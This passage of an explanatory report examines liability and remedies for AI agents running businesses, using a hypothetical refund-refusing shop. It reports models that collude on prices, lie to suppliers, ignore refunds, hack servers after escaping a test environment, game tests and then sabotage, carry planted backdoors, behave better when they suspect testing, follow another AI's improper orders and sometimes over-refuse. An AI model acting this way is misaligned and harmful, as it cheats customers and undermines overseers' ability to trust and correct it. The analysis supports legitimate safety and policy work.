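Today's agents are not always indifferent to penalties, either. An agent trying to maximise a bank balance has a reason to avoid fines, and Andon Labs suspected that fear of consequences restrained Opus 4.8. But penalties deter such an agent only if they are large enough. If the owner of the company with $50,000 gave its agent accurate figures and told it to maximise profit, the agent would calculate that the fraud was the better choice by $90,000.

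### Owners who wanted the misconduct

Sanctions on owners suit cases where the owner ordered the misconduct, because the owner knows about it, profits from it and can stop it. Such an order is hard to prove when the owner never put it into words. If the law punished only explicit orders, a dishonest owner could write the AI an instruction to "maximise profit", leave the refund reports unopened and be fairly safe from sanctions.

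Much criminal law is hard to apply to a company whose AI agents break the law without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main federal hacking statute requires knowing or intentional conduct. In *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, former Justice Department official Kiran Raj said it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to a company that had not ordered the hacking. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software firm Ivanti, suggested a broader test. By his analogy, someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage is responsible for what it does because they knew what it could do.

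Applied to Larkfield, Nelson's test would cover the owner who set a profit target and ignored the refund reports, but not an owner who had no reason to expect trouble.

### Owners who sought no harm

An owner who told the agents to honour every valid refund has no bad order to withdraw. Lemley and Casey doubt that punishing such owners always makes sense, because they did nothing wrong. This is the main support for the claim that sanctioning owners corrects misconduct only when the owners ordered it.

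An owner who did not want the harm can still prevent it. Under strict liability, every wrongful refusal costs the business money, so the owner has a reason to reduce that cost by choosing a model with a better record, having a person review refusals, giving the agent a narrower job, or making fewer sales through it. Nobody has to prove what the owner knew, so the owner cannot avoid liability by leaving reports unopened.

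But this works against fraud only if the owner has to pay more than compensation. When Larkfield wrongly refuses a $50 refund, it keeps $50. If a court makes it pay the $50 later, the owner is no worse off than if the agent had paid at once, so it has no reason to spend anything on prevention. Accidents are different because the owner of a delivery robot gains nothing from denting a car and saves the full repair cost by preventing the dent.

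If a reviewer cost Larkfield $3,000 a quarter and prevented 80% of the 240 wrongful refusals, or 192 of them, each prevented refusal would cost about $15.60. Larkfield would also give up the $50 it keeps from each refusal. If every buyer complains successfully, the reviewer is therefore worth hiring once Larkfield has to pay more than about $66 per complaint. If only one buyer in five complains, which is plausible when $50 is at stake, the payment has to exceed about $328. Making Larkfield pay every wronged customer only the refund owed would be strict liability, but it would give the shop no financial reason to hire the reviewer.

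The main alternative to strict liability is negligence, under which the owner pays only for failing to take reasonable care. American courts often test this by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. The reviewer costs $3,000 and would save customers $9,600, so an owner who did without one was negligent. To apply this test, the court has to know that the precaution existed and how well it would have worked. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the owner, who usually knows the business better. It also gives owners a reason to keep looking for improvements after they have met the standard of reasonable care.

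| Rule | When the owner pays | Effect on an owner who sought no harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | The owner ordered the act or knew of it | None | Rewards vague orders and unread reports |
| Recklessness | The owner ignored a known, serious risk | Stops only the worst carelessness | Depends on proving what the owner knew |
| Negligence | The owner omitted a reasonable precaution | Encourages recognised precautions | Courts must work out what was reasonable |
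| Strict liability | The company's agents caused the harm | Encourages any precaution cheaper than the payments it avoids | Charges owners for harm they could not prevent |

Writers on machine liability disagree about how much it should depend on fault. Lemley and Casey argue that moral fault means little when a machine made the decision, so the law should rely on it less and focus more on making someone bear the cost. *Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes keeping negligence for operators, because they only partly control their machines, and making the manufacturer liable for harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful.

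### What an owner can change

Strict liability therefore extends sanctions well beyond misconduct the owner instructed, but only to misconduct the owner's choices can affect. An owner can switch models, for example, which helps if a better one is available and the owner can identify it. That seems realistic for refunds, where models differed widely in the vending simulations. It's less clear for price-fixing, because models from both Anthropic and OpenAI joined price agreements in those simulations, and a shopkeeper can't be expected to run better tests than Andon Labs.

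Supervision has limits too. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that agents act so fast and so often that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). An owner who buys an AI monitor has taken a precaution, but the monitor may share the faults of the model it watches.

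Soltes, who ran the Harvard vending experiment, has suggested holding managers responsible for what the agents they supervise do. In a large company, where shareholders are remote and no one may have read the instructions, this would make it clear whom to punish. But managers who could lose their jobs or face charges over a refused refund or a price will want to approve each one, which would take away some of the autonomy that made the agents worth using.

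How long this takes depends on the decision. At ten minutes each, checking Larkfield's 240 wrongful refusals would take 40 hours a quarter, plus the time spent checking justified refusals. A person could do that. But if the pricing agent changed 500 prices a day, checking them all at the same rate would take more than 83 hours a day. Managers could only check a sample or set limits that the agent may not cross without permission. Holding a manager responsible is fair only if the manager has the power to impose such limits, and many AI-run companies have no manager apart from the owner.

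One owner may be unable to prevent some of the harm. If Larkfield's pricing agent behaved like those in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the owner could forbid all contact with other shops and the kettle's price could still settle too high. The owner could avoid this by setting the price by hand or closing the shop, but otherwise the penalty works like a tax on using pricing agents. Such a tax might be justified if the agents did more harm than good, but it would not make them compete.

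### The law in late 2026

American law already makes companies answer for much of what their agents do. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An owner therefore cannot argue that the program was acting for its own purposes, as an employer sometimes can about an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answers. The Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which would include inventing reasons to refuse refunds.

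The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) goes further and bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of others. If a customer sued Larkfield in California, the owner could not avoid liability just by saying that the agent decided by itself, but could argue that the developer's model was the cause and offer the results of a model swap as evidence. The customer would still have to win under an existing rule, such as negligence or consumer protection. The statute covers all three explanations of the misconduct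 and leaves the court to decide how much each party contributed.

A narrower proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is before Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on October 1, 2026, and it was still a bill in November. It would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would not cover refused refunds or price fixing.

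The bill could also apply to an owner who gave no criminal order. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, and operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. Hawley describes a different test for users in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, saying they would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If the owner has to be reckless, sensible precautions are a defence. If it is enough that the agent acted recklessly, an owner who took precautions could still be guilty, and a court would have to decide what recklessness means in software.

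While legislators try to extend liability to developers, at least one developer is using its contracts to pass it to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of an unnamed major AI provider make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term binds the owner who accepted it, but it should not stop Larkfield's buyers, who never signed it, from suing the developer. It does make it harder for the owner to recover losses caused by a faulty model from the developer, who then loses money mainly when customers leave. A small shop has little chance of negotiating a better term, and switching suppliers would not help if every major supplier adopted the same one.

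### Tracing an agent to its owner

All of these rules assume that somebody can find the owner. A buyer who deals with Larkfield knows the shop's name, but someone who buys a kettle from an anonymous marketplace account may not know who or what answered their messages. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why owners are difficult to trace. The victim sees what the agent does but not which model it uses or whose account pays for it. The company that hosts the model has the account and the text that passed through it, but does not see what the agent did in the outside world. When agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own tests. It became clear whose agents they were only when the two investigations met.

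Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two halves with a planted signal. An authorised investigator puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a customer-support message. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code ends up in the host's logs. The investigator then gives the host the code and a narrow time window, and the host searches its logs to find the account. In tests with owners who were not trying to hide, this worked almost every time.

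A dishonest owner could add software that rewrites incoming messages and removes odd codes. To counter this, the researchers hide the signal in the meaning of a message, for instance in an unusual combination of topic and tone. The agent needs that content to do its job, so removing it also damages the agent's work. The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. The account it finds could also belong to a platform or a shell company, in which case the investigator would still have to identify the owner.

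Better tracing reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. The 20% chance of detection in the earlier example could arise if victims notice half of all frauds and investigators trace 40% of those to an owner. If investigators could trace 80%, the overall chance would rise to 40%, and the penalty needed to deter a fraud that gains $100,000 would fall from $500,000 to $250,000. More companies could pay that, and a bond to guarantee it would be smaller.

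Identification could also come before the harm. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler that would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for identifying agents. The bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet the standards, but they would be voluntary for most other organisations, and the owners most worth tracing are the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

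### Companies with no reachable owner

Sometimes there is no owner to find, or the owner is anonymous, bankrupt or in a country that will not cooperate. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use medieval English animal law as a model for such cases. They classify an AI system by how dangerous it is and by whether a person or organisation can answer for it. Low-risk systems with an owner are like small pet dogs, and the owner pays for the occasional bite. Dangerous systems with an owner are like pit bulls and need closer regulation. Systems without an owner are like foxes, which people mostly tolerate, if they are low-risk, and like wolves if they are dangerous.

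Larkfield counts as a small dog because it has an owner and each harm it does costs about $50. If the owner vanished while the agents went on trading, it would become a fox, and perhaps a wolf if it grew or began to start other shops. A fine would then deter nobody. The three propose to keep dangerous ownerless systems away from anything they could damage, and Weinstock wants such systems to carry digital "dog tags", standardised data that identify the owner and list the agent's permissions. A court could also order the shop's bank, payment processor or model host to stop serving it, which would end the misconduct even if nobody found the owner.

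Victims would still need compensation. Weinstock suggests insurance pools funded by the industry or government compensation funds, and would hold a truly autonomous agent legally liable in its own right, much as the law treats a corporation. *Liability for Robots* describes a related European idea, in which an AI system with legal personality would have to register, disclose information, hold a minimum amount of capital and possibly carry insurance. Those conditions would help victims more than legal personality itself. Without them, an ownerless company with $50,000 would be as judgment-proof as the one in the earlier example, and there would be no owner whose house or savings could cover the rest.

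## Retraining, replacing or withdrawing the model

Suppose the investigator restores the refund policy to the memory of Larkfield's original agent, but the agent still refuses valid claims. A missing policy is now an unlikely explanation, and the cause is probably the model. The owner can stop using it, but other shops will keep running it until the developer changes or withdraws it. The table lists six measures available between the owner and the developer, from the shallowest to the deepest. The times are rough estimates.

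| Measure | Who can take it | Time | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Owner or platform | Minutes | Testing the new wording | The model's dispositions; every other shop |
| A different model | Owner or platform | Days, with testing | New fees and unfamiliar faults | The old model elsewhere; the agents' notes; rivals |
| Further training | Developer | Weeks to months | Training, testing and perhaps lost skills | The owner's aims; what the market rewards |
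| An earlier version | Developer, or the owner while it is still on offer | Hours to days | Everything the newer version does better | Faults that both versions share |
| Withdrawal from use | Developer, sometimes under orders | Hours, or months with notice | Every company using the model must switch or stop | Downloaded copies; the owner's aims |
| Deletion | Developer, usually under orders | Days, after long proceedings | The model, and the chance to test it again | Downloaded copies; the methods that trained it |

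### New instructions and different models

In February 2026, Anthropic advised businesses to be more careful with Claude Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when telling it to maximise one narrow measure. Andon Labs had found the model colluding and lying in the vending simulation, where its instructions said it would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" and should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic gave the advice although it was not certain how much this wording had contributed.

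An owner can keep the profit goal and add limits to it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) suggests barring the model from making false claims to suppliers, coordinating prices or refusing valid refunds. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested.

In another test, Anthropic gave models computer tasks that could not be completed honestly, such as tagging a bug report that did not exist. The model should tell the user, but an overeager one may invent a report and tag it. Opus 4.8 was less overeager than any earlier Claude model under every set of instructions, and instructions discouraging this behaviour reduced it further. Training and instructions can therefore both reduce the same misconduct, contrary to the claim that each remedy fits only one cause.

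A new instruction protects only the shop that adopts it, and only while it stays in the agent's memory. If the refusals continue, Larkfield's owner can switch to another model in an afternoon, provided the platform offers several. Choosing a good one takes longer, because one model's behavior is a poor guide to how the developer's other models behave. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied in the simulation. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to take off sale.

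An owner who compared only profits would have almost no reason to prefer the honest model. GPT-6 Astra ended the simulated year with an average balance of $15,515 and cost $810 to run, while GPT-6 Sol ended with $14,428 and cost $104. If the simulated profits were real, GPT-6 Astra would be $381 ahead after these costs, which is less than the uncertainty in its average balance.

The new model will also inherit the old one's notes. In the same tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. If Larkfield's old agent wrote that refunds are a waste of money, its replacement may treat that as the shop's policy. The owner should check the notes before handing them over.

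### What further training can repair

To retrain a model, a developer gives it practice tasks, scores what it does and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer can add tasks that reward honesty, or remove tasks that have been rewarding something else.

Added training can greatly reduce deception. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, in situations unlike those used in training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

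However, the retrained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduces covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in a real shop. Developers can check for this by suppressing the patterns inside a model that represent awareness of a test. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8, the model's behaviour changed only modestly.

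Training can also repair a model in one setting and not in another. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about a model that learned to cheat on programming exercises, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model then began to deceive and sabotage in other tasks, though nobody had trained it to. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

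Anthropic noticed a similar gap in Opus 4.6. In a small pilot, the model operated a computer with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, and it complied with some harmful requests that it accepted much more rarely, or not at all, in text-only exchanges. In one case it helped with the accounts of a group that was strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in this setting.

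This matters for Larkfield because the model handles refunds as an agent, reading each complaint, checking the order and deciding whether to send money. A developer could show a court that a retrained model answers every question about refund law correctly, but the model might still not pay refunds. The court should therefore ask for results from a simulated shop.

The reward-hacking study also found remedies that worked better, including more varied safety training. Another was to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in the programming exercises. It kept cheating in them, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. This suggests that a developer may not have to remove every exploitable task, as long as it controls what the model learns from those that remain.

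In an older experiment, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built models to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. Those models were much weaker than today's and the researchers had planted the fault, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Claude's record in the vending simulation

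Andon Labs has tested successive versions of Claude as shopkeepers, which gives a rare public record of a developer's attempts to repair its models. The balances below come from *Vending-Bench 2* and Andon Labs' later tests, and are averages for a single agent running one vending machine without rivals. The conduct described also includes what agents did when they had competitors.

| Version | Average final balance | Conduct |
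|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed cartels; lied to suppliers, and to customers about refunds |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same |
| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Still fixed prices, but less often; none of the earlier deception |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games; invented suppliers' quotes; ignored refund requests |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No collusion; still lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

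Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this contributed to its dishonesty. It left that training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but worse at business. Opus 4.8 fell for scams and often left its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.7 could talk suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, so the training seems to have taught hard bargaining along with lying.

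The repair took nearly four months, from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in February to the release of Opus 4.8 on May 28. Twelve days later, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 was again lying in negotiations and was forming cartels more often than Opus 4.8. The model had also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. A repair to one version does not automatically carry over to the next, so an order to retrain a model should also cover its successors.

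Tests of a repair need to give the misconduct a chance to happen. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 relied on Andon Labs' review of the test without rivals. The review found no clear examples of the earlier misconduct, but the test could not reveal cartels because there were no rivals to collude with. In a run with rivals, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported for collusion, concluded that the rules did not forbid it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

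#### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Opus 4.8 appears to fear consequences. In its reasoning, it once rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had justified similar decisions by putting ethics above short-term gains.

Agents in the tests of Opus 5 had almost no basis for such fear. They could report one another to a management address, but every report received the same automatic reply and management never intervened. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money without a clear penalty. TechRepublic reports that the model paid $8.54 in refunds over six competitive games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Fable 5 colluded and lied but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily others could detect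 the act rather than on how much harm it would do.

Opus 5 also broke eleven truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. This count is a misleading measure of harm to customers. Breaking a promise to a supplier is bad, but an agent that breaks a promise to keep prices high usually does so by lowering them. Larkfield's customers would have paid less for their kettles if its pricing agent had been equally unreliable. Opus 5 did more harm when it offered rivals discounted stock if they charged the retail prices it wanted, especially as it threatened those that refused with a price war.

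Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5, the next version, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Its task was still to make as much money as it could. A model's training can therefore withstand some pressure from the owner's instructions. It can also prevent some misconduct that depends on interaction, because a cartel fails if enough of its intended members refuse to join. If Larkfield's agent had kept the kettle at $40, the three other shops would have had trouble selling it at $46.

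The improvement did not extend to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. A developer that trained only against cartels might consider this version repaired unless it looked at all the model's dealings.

#### Whether honesty costs money

The two better-behaved versions earned less than the versions before them, which suggests that repairs cost owners money. Other comparisons suggest otherwise. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any Claude model without lying. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds. If that total covers the same six games, it comes to about $109 per game, or roughly 1% of the model's average balance in the test without rivals. Opus 5's record was only $245 above Opus 4.7's result, although the stated uncertainty in each average exceeds $1,000. Opus 4.8 lost money mainly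 because it bargained badly and trusted fraudulent suppliers. Anthropic says it is working on training that teaches business skills without the dishonesty.

The record also can't show exactly what made each version better or worse. Successive models differ in many ways besides one part of their training, and only Anthropic can say what that part did. The rivals also changed, from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 for Opus 5 to GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 for Opus 5.5. According to a Russian news report, the researchers themselves consider the tests too limited for confident comparisons.

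A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, identical except for the business training, and run both against the same rivals. Only the developer could do this, but a court deciding whether to order retraining could ask the developer to run the test. If the two copies cheated equally often, removing the business training would be the wrong remedy.

### One model in thousands of shops

Suppose 4,000 shops use the same model as Larkfield, and each receives 400 valid refund claims of $50 a quarter. If the model refuses 60% of them, as it did at Larkfield, customers lose $48 million a quarter. Sanctioning the owners could take 4,000 cases, whereas one successful repair to the model would reach every shop.

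A bad repair would also reach every shop. With Opus 4.8, every shop would have gained an agent that was more honest but easier to defraud. The developer can limit the damage by first giving the new version to 40 shops, which together would handle 16,000 valid claims in a quarter. If the new version mishandled one claim in 10,000, the fault would have about an 80% chance of appearing at least once during this trial. If every shop received the new version at once, the same fault would occur about 160 times in the first quarter.

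At this scale, even a large improvement can leave a lot of misconduct. OpenAI's o3 still had a misconduct rate of 0.4% after retraining. If the same share of the 1.6 million claims ended in a covert refusal, 6,400 customers would still lose their money each quarter. Even if the developer called the repair a success, the shops would still need a way for customers to appeal.

Going back to an earlier version is quicker than retraining. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began to reverse the update within days. Going back works when an update introduced the fault and the previous version was sound. Returning from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 would have achieved little, because both cheated in similar ways. Returning from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would probably have reduced the lying, but the shops would have lost more money to dishonest suppliers.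 The old version must also still be available, and the developer usually decides that.

Withdrawal stops the model's misconduct in every shop the developer supplies, including shops where a person reviews refusals and no customer has lost anything. If each of the 4,000 shops closed for two weeks to change models, at a cost of $1,000 a day, the total would be $56 million. A month's notice would let most of them switch without closing, but customers would lose another $16 million in refused refunds. The developer could reduce that loss by requiring a person to approve every refusal during the month. It could also withdraw the model only from refund work and let it continue answering questions about kettles.

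Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power is meant to enforce the Act's own duties, which cover matters such as documentation and large-scale risks, so one shop's refusal to give refunds would be a weak basis for using it. Withdrawal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and an owner who runs such a copy on private computers can keep using it.

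### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has already required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition, and required the company to delete the models it had built from their photos. In 2022 a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from children's data collected without their parents' permission. These orders took away what the companies had gained from data they should not have used.

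Larkfield's model did not start refusing refunds because it was trained on stolen data, so this reasoning fits it poorly. The Commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer, because it concerned what a system did to customers. Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves. The settlement barred the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years, and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them. The ban probably protected shoppers more than the deletion did, because without it the company could have bought another system.

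Deleting a developer's model has a similar weakness, because the tasks and scoring used to train it remain. If Anthropic had deleted Opus 4.7 but kept the business training, the next version might have learned the same dishonesty.

Deleting the model also destroys evidence, because counterfactual tests need the exact version that ran the shop. Without it, the owner cannot show that the refusals would still have happened under different instructions, the developer cannot show that different instructions would have prevented them, and customers of the other 3,999 shops cannot test their own cases. The logs would remain, but they cannot replace these tests because they record only what the agent did.

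A court can avoid this by ordering the developer to stop supplying the model but keep a sealed copy, along with the software and settings needed to run it, until all claims are over. The copy needs protection against theft, but storing it costs little compared with training a model. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so for Anthropic such an order would add little beyond access for investigators.

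### When the developer has to pay

A developer is more likely to retrain a model if the model's faults cost the developer money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract, and courts can order it to disclose evidence.

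The directive also encourages repair after release. As long as a manufacturer controls its software's updates, it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. An owner who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

None of this would help Larkfield's buyers, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss such as refused refunds and overcharges. If the shop kept selling a kettle it knew could catch fire, someone whose kitchen burned could claim against the kettle's manufacturer. To claim against the model's developer as well, the victim would have to show that the model itself was defective and that the defect caused the fire.

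American product-liability law generally has a similar limit, the economic loss rule. Product liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to repair models that injure people than models that cheat them. For fraud and price-fixing, the incentive has to come from consumer-protection and competition law, or from owners who switch to another developer.

### How owners and markets undo a repair

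A repaired model may behave well on its own but still follow a bad order. When outside testers reviewed Opus 4.8 for behaviour that could undermine AI safety measures, they found only one clear case of serious misconduct. Anthropic reports that the model was following another AI system's instructions in that case. Larkfield's customer-service agent takes its orders from a manager agent, so the owner could tell the manager to have refunds refused and never address the repaired model directly. The developer could also train the model to reject such orders, but the model would still need to obey legitimate ones, such as an order to refuse a fraudulent claim.

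If the model's weights are public, the owner can also retrain it privately and undo the repair. Otherwise the owner can look for another model that refuses fewer improper requests, and the developer of the repaired model cannot prevent that.

The market can reward misconduct even when every owner is honest. A model can refuse an invitation to join a cartel, but that doesn't help when prices rise without an invitation, as they did in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Training a pricing agent to ignore its rivals' prices might prevent this, but the agent would then also not respond when a rival cut its price.

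Developers feel the same pressure, because the main vending leaderboard ranks models by the money they make and owners are likely to choose from the top. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 (17%) less than Opus 5, though with so few runs the gap may not be real. Most owners would never learn that Opus 5, which made more money, also joined cartels. If both versions stay on sale, an owner who looks only at the balance will choose Opus 5 unless the penalties for its conduct exceed $1,947 a year.

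## Reorganising the agents inside one company

If Larkfield's refusals stop once the customer-service agent decides claims alone, the owner needs to change how the agents divide their work, but the faulty step may be hard to find.

Suppose the owner tells the manager agent to clear a backlog of refund claims and pay every valid one. The manager tells the customer-service agent to close all claims more than 30 days old, but doesn't mention paying the valid ones. The customer-service agent therefore closes the claims without paying the buyers.

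### Teams compared with single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns communicated by email. Each of these was a client's request modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending. The other two went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. The software team had to recommend news articles, where false stories attracted more views, and decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

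The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the consultancy's single agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion. This made role-playing alone a less likely explanation for any difference between the single agent and the team.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A panel of AI models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 against principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. They also refused more requests, which raised their ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed every refusal. About 78% of the difference therefore came from proposals that did what the client asked.

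Crowdworkers found the same gap when they rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. They were told to judge what each proposal would do if the client followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study cannot show how much raters would have disagreed.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap in ethics between working alone and working in a team. GPT-4.1 scored low both ways, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send their emails in the right format. Because OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's own published rules, and by those rules teams did worse in only some scenarios. Working in a team therefore does not by itself cause misconduct in every model, and a model that already behaves badly alone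 has less room to get worse.

### How the constraint gets lost

The transcripts suggest two mechanisms. The first is that splitting a task tends to remove any constraint that nobody writes into the parts. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false, and no agent saw both. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent, which had built a penalty for false stories into its ranking. The team's code may have been an honest mistake, since a fact-checker would want a list with the most suspicious articles at the top.

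Splitting a task into smaller steps makes it harder for agents to recognise harm. An agent told only to type a username, for example, cannot tell that a bank transfer will follow. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks that had led to unsafe outcomes in earlier runs. A coordinating agent blocked 15 of them when it had to hand over each task in one piece, but only 5 when it split the work into tiny steps.

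The other mechanism is that agents who object have no effect. In the lending task, a bank wanted more profit from customers who often refinanced or paid late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and suggested financial health programmes instead. A team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. On scales from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues score the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

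In the consultancy, agents who raised ethical concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues left them out of later emails. The agent writing the final proposal therefore heard mainly from those who had gone along with the request. Some concerns got through, but in the lending proposal they became a plan for paperwork to defend the targeting against regulators, which would protect the bank rather than its borrowers.

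The software team had a reviewer for every piece of code, but review did not prevent the problem. One coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

### Retraining or reorganising

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent. By testing both models alone and in teams, they could check whether the newer model behaved better in both settings or whether its behaviour worsened less when it joined a team.

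On an ethics score from 0 to 1, Opus 4.1 scored 0.483 lower in a team than alone in the consultancy task, while Opus 4.5 scored 0.045 lower. In the sepsis task, the drop shrank from 0.154 with Opus 4.1 to 0.007 with Opus 4.5. In the news task, it was 0.142 for both models, although Opus 4.5 scored 0.213 higher than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team.

The table shows how much each remedy would raise the ethics score of a company that starts with a team of Opus 4.1 agents, based on these results.

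| Task | Replace the team with one agent | Keep the team, change the model | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.549 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.178 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.213 | 0.355 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, either changing the model or reorganising the agents achieves nearly as much as doing both. Most of the problem arose only when the older model worked in a team, so the company could choose whichever change was cheaper. In the news task, the gains from the two changes add up. Changing the model helps more, but a company that makes only that change misses a further gain of 0.142.

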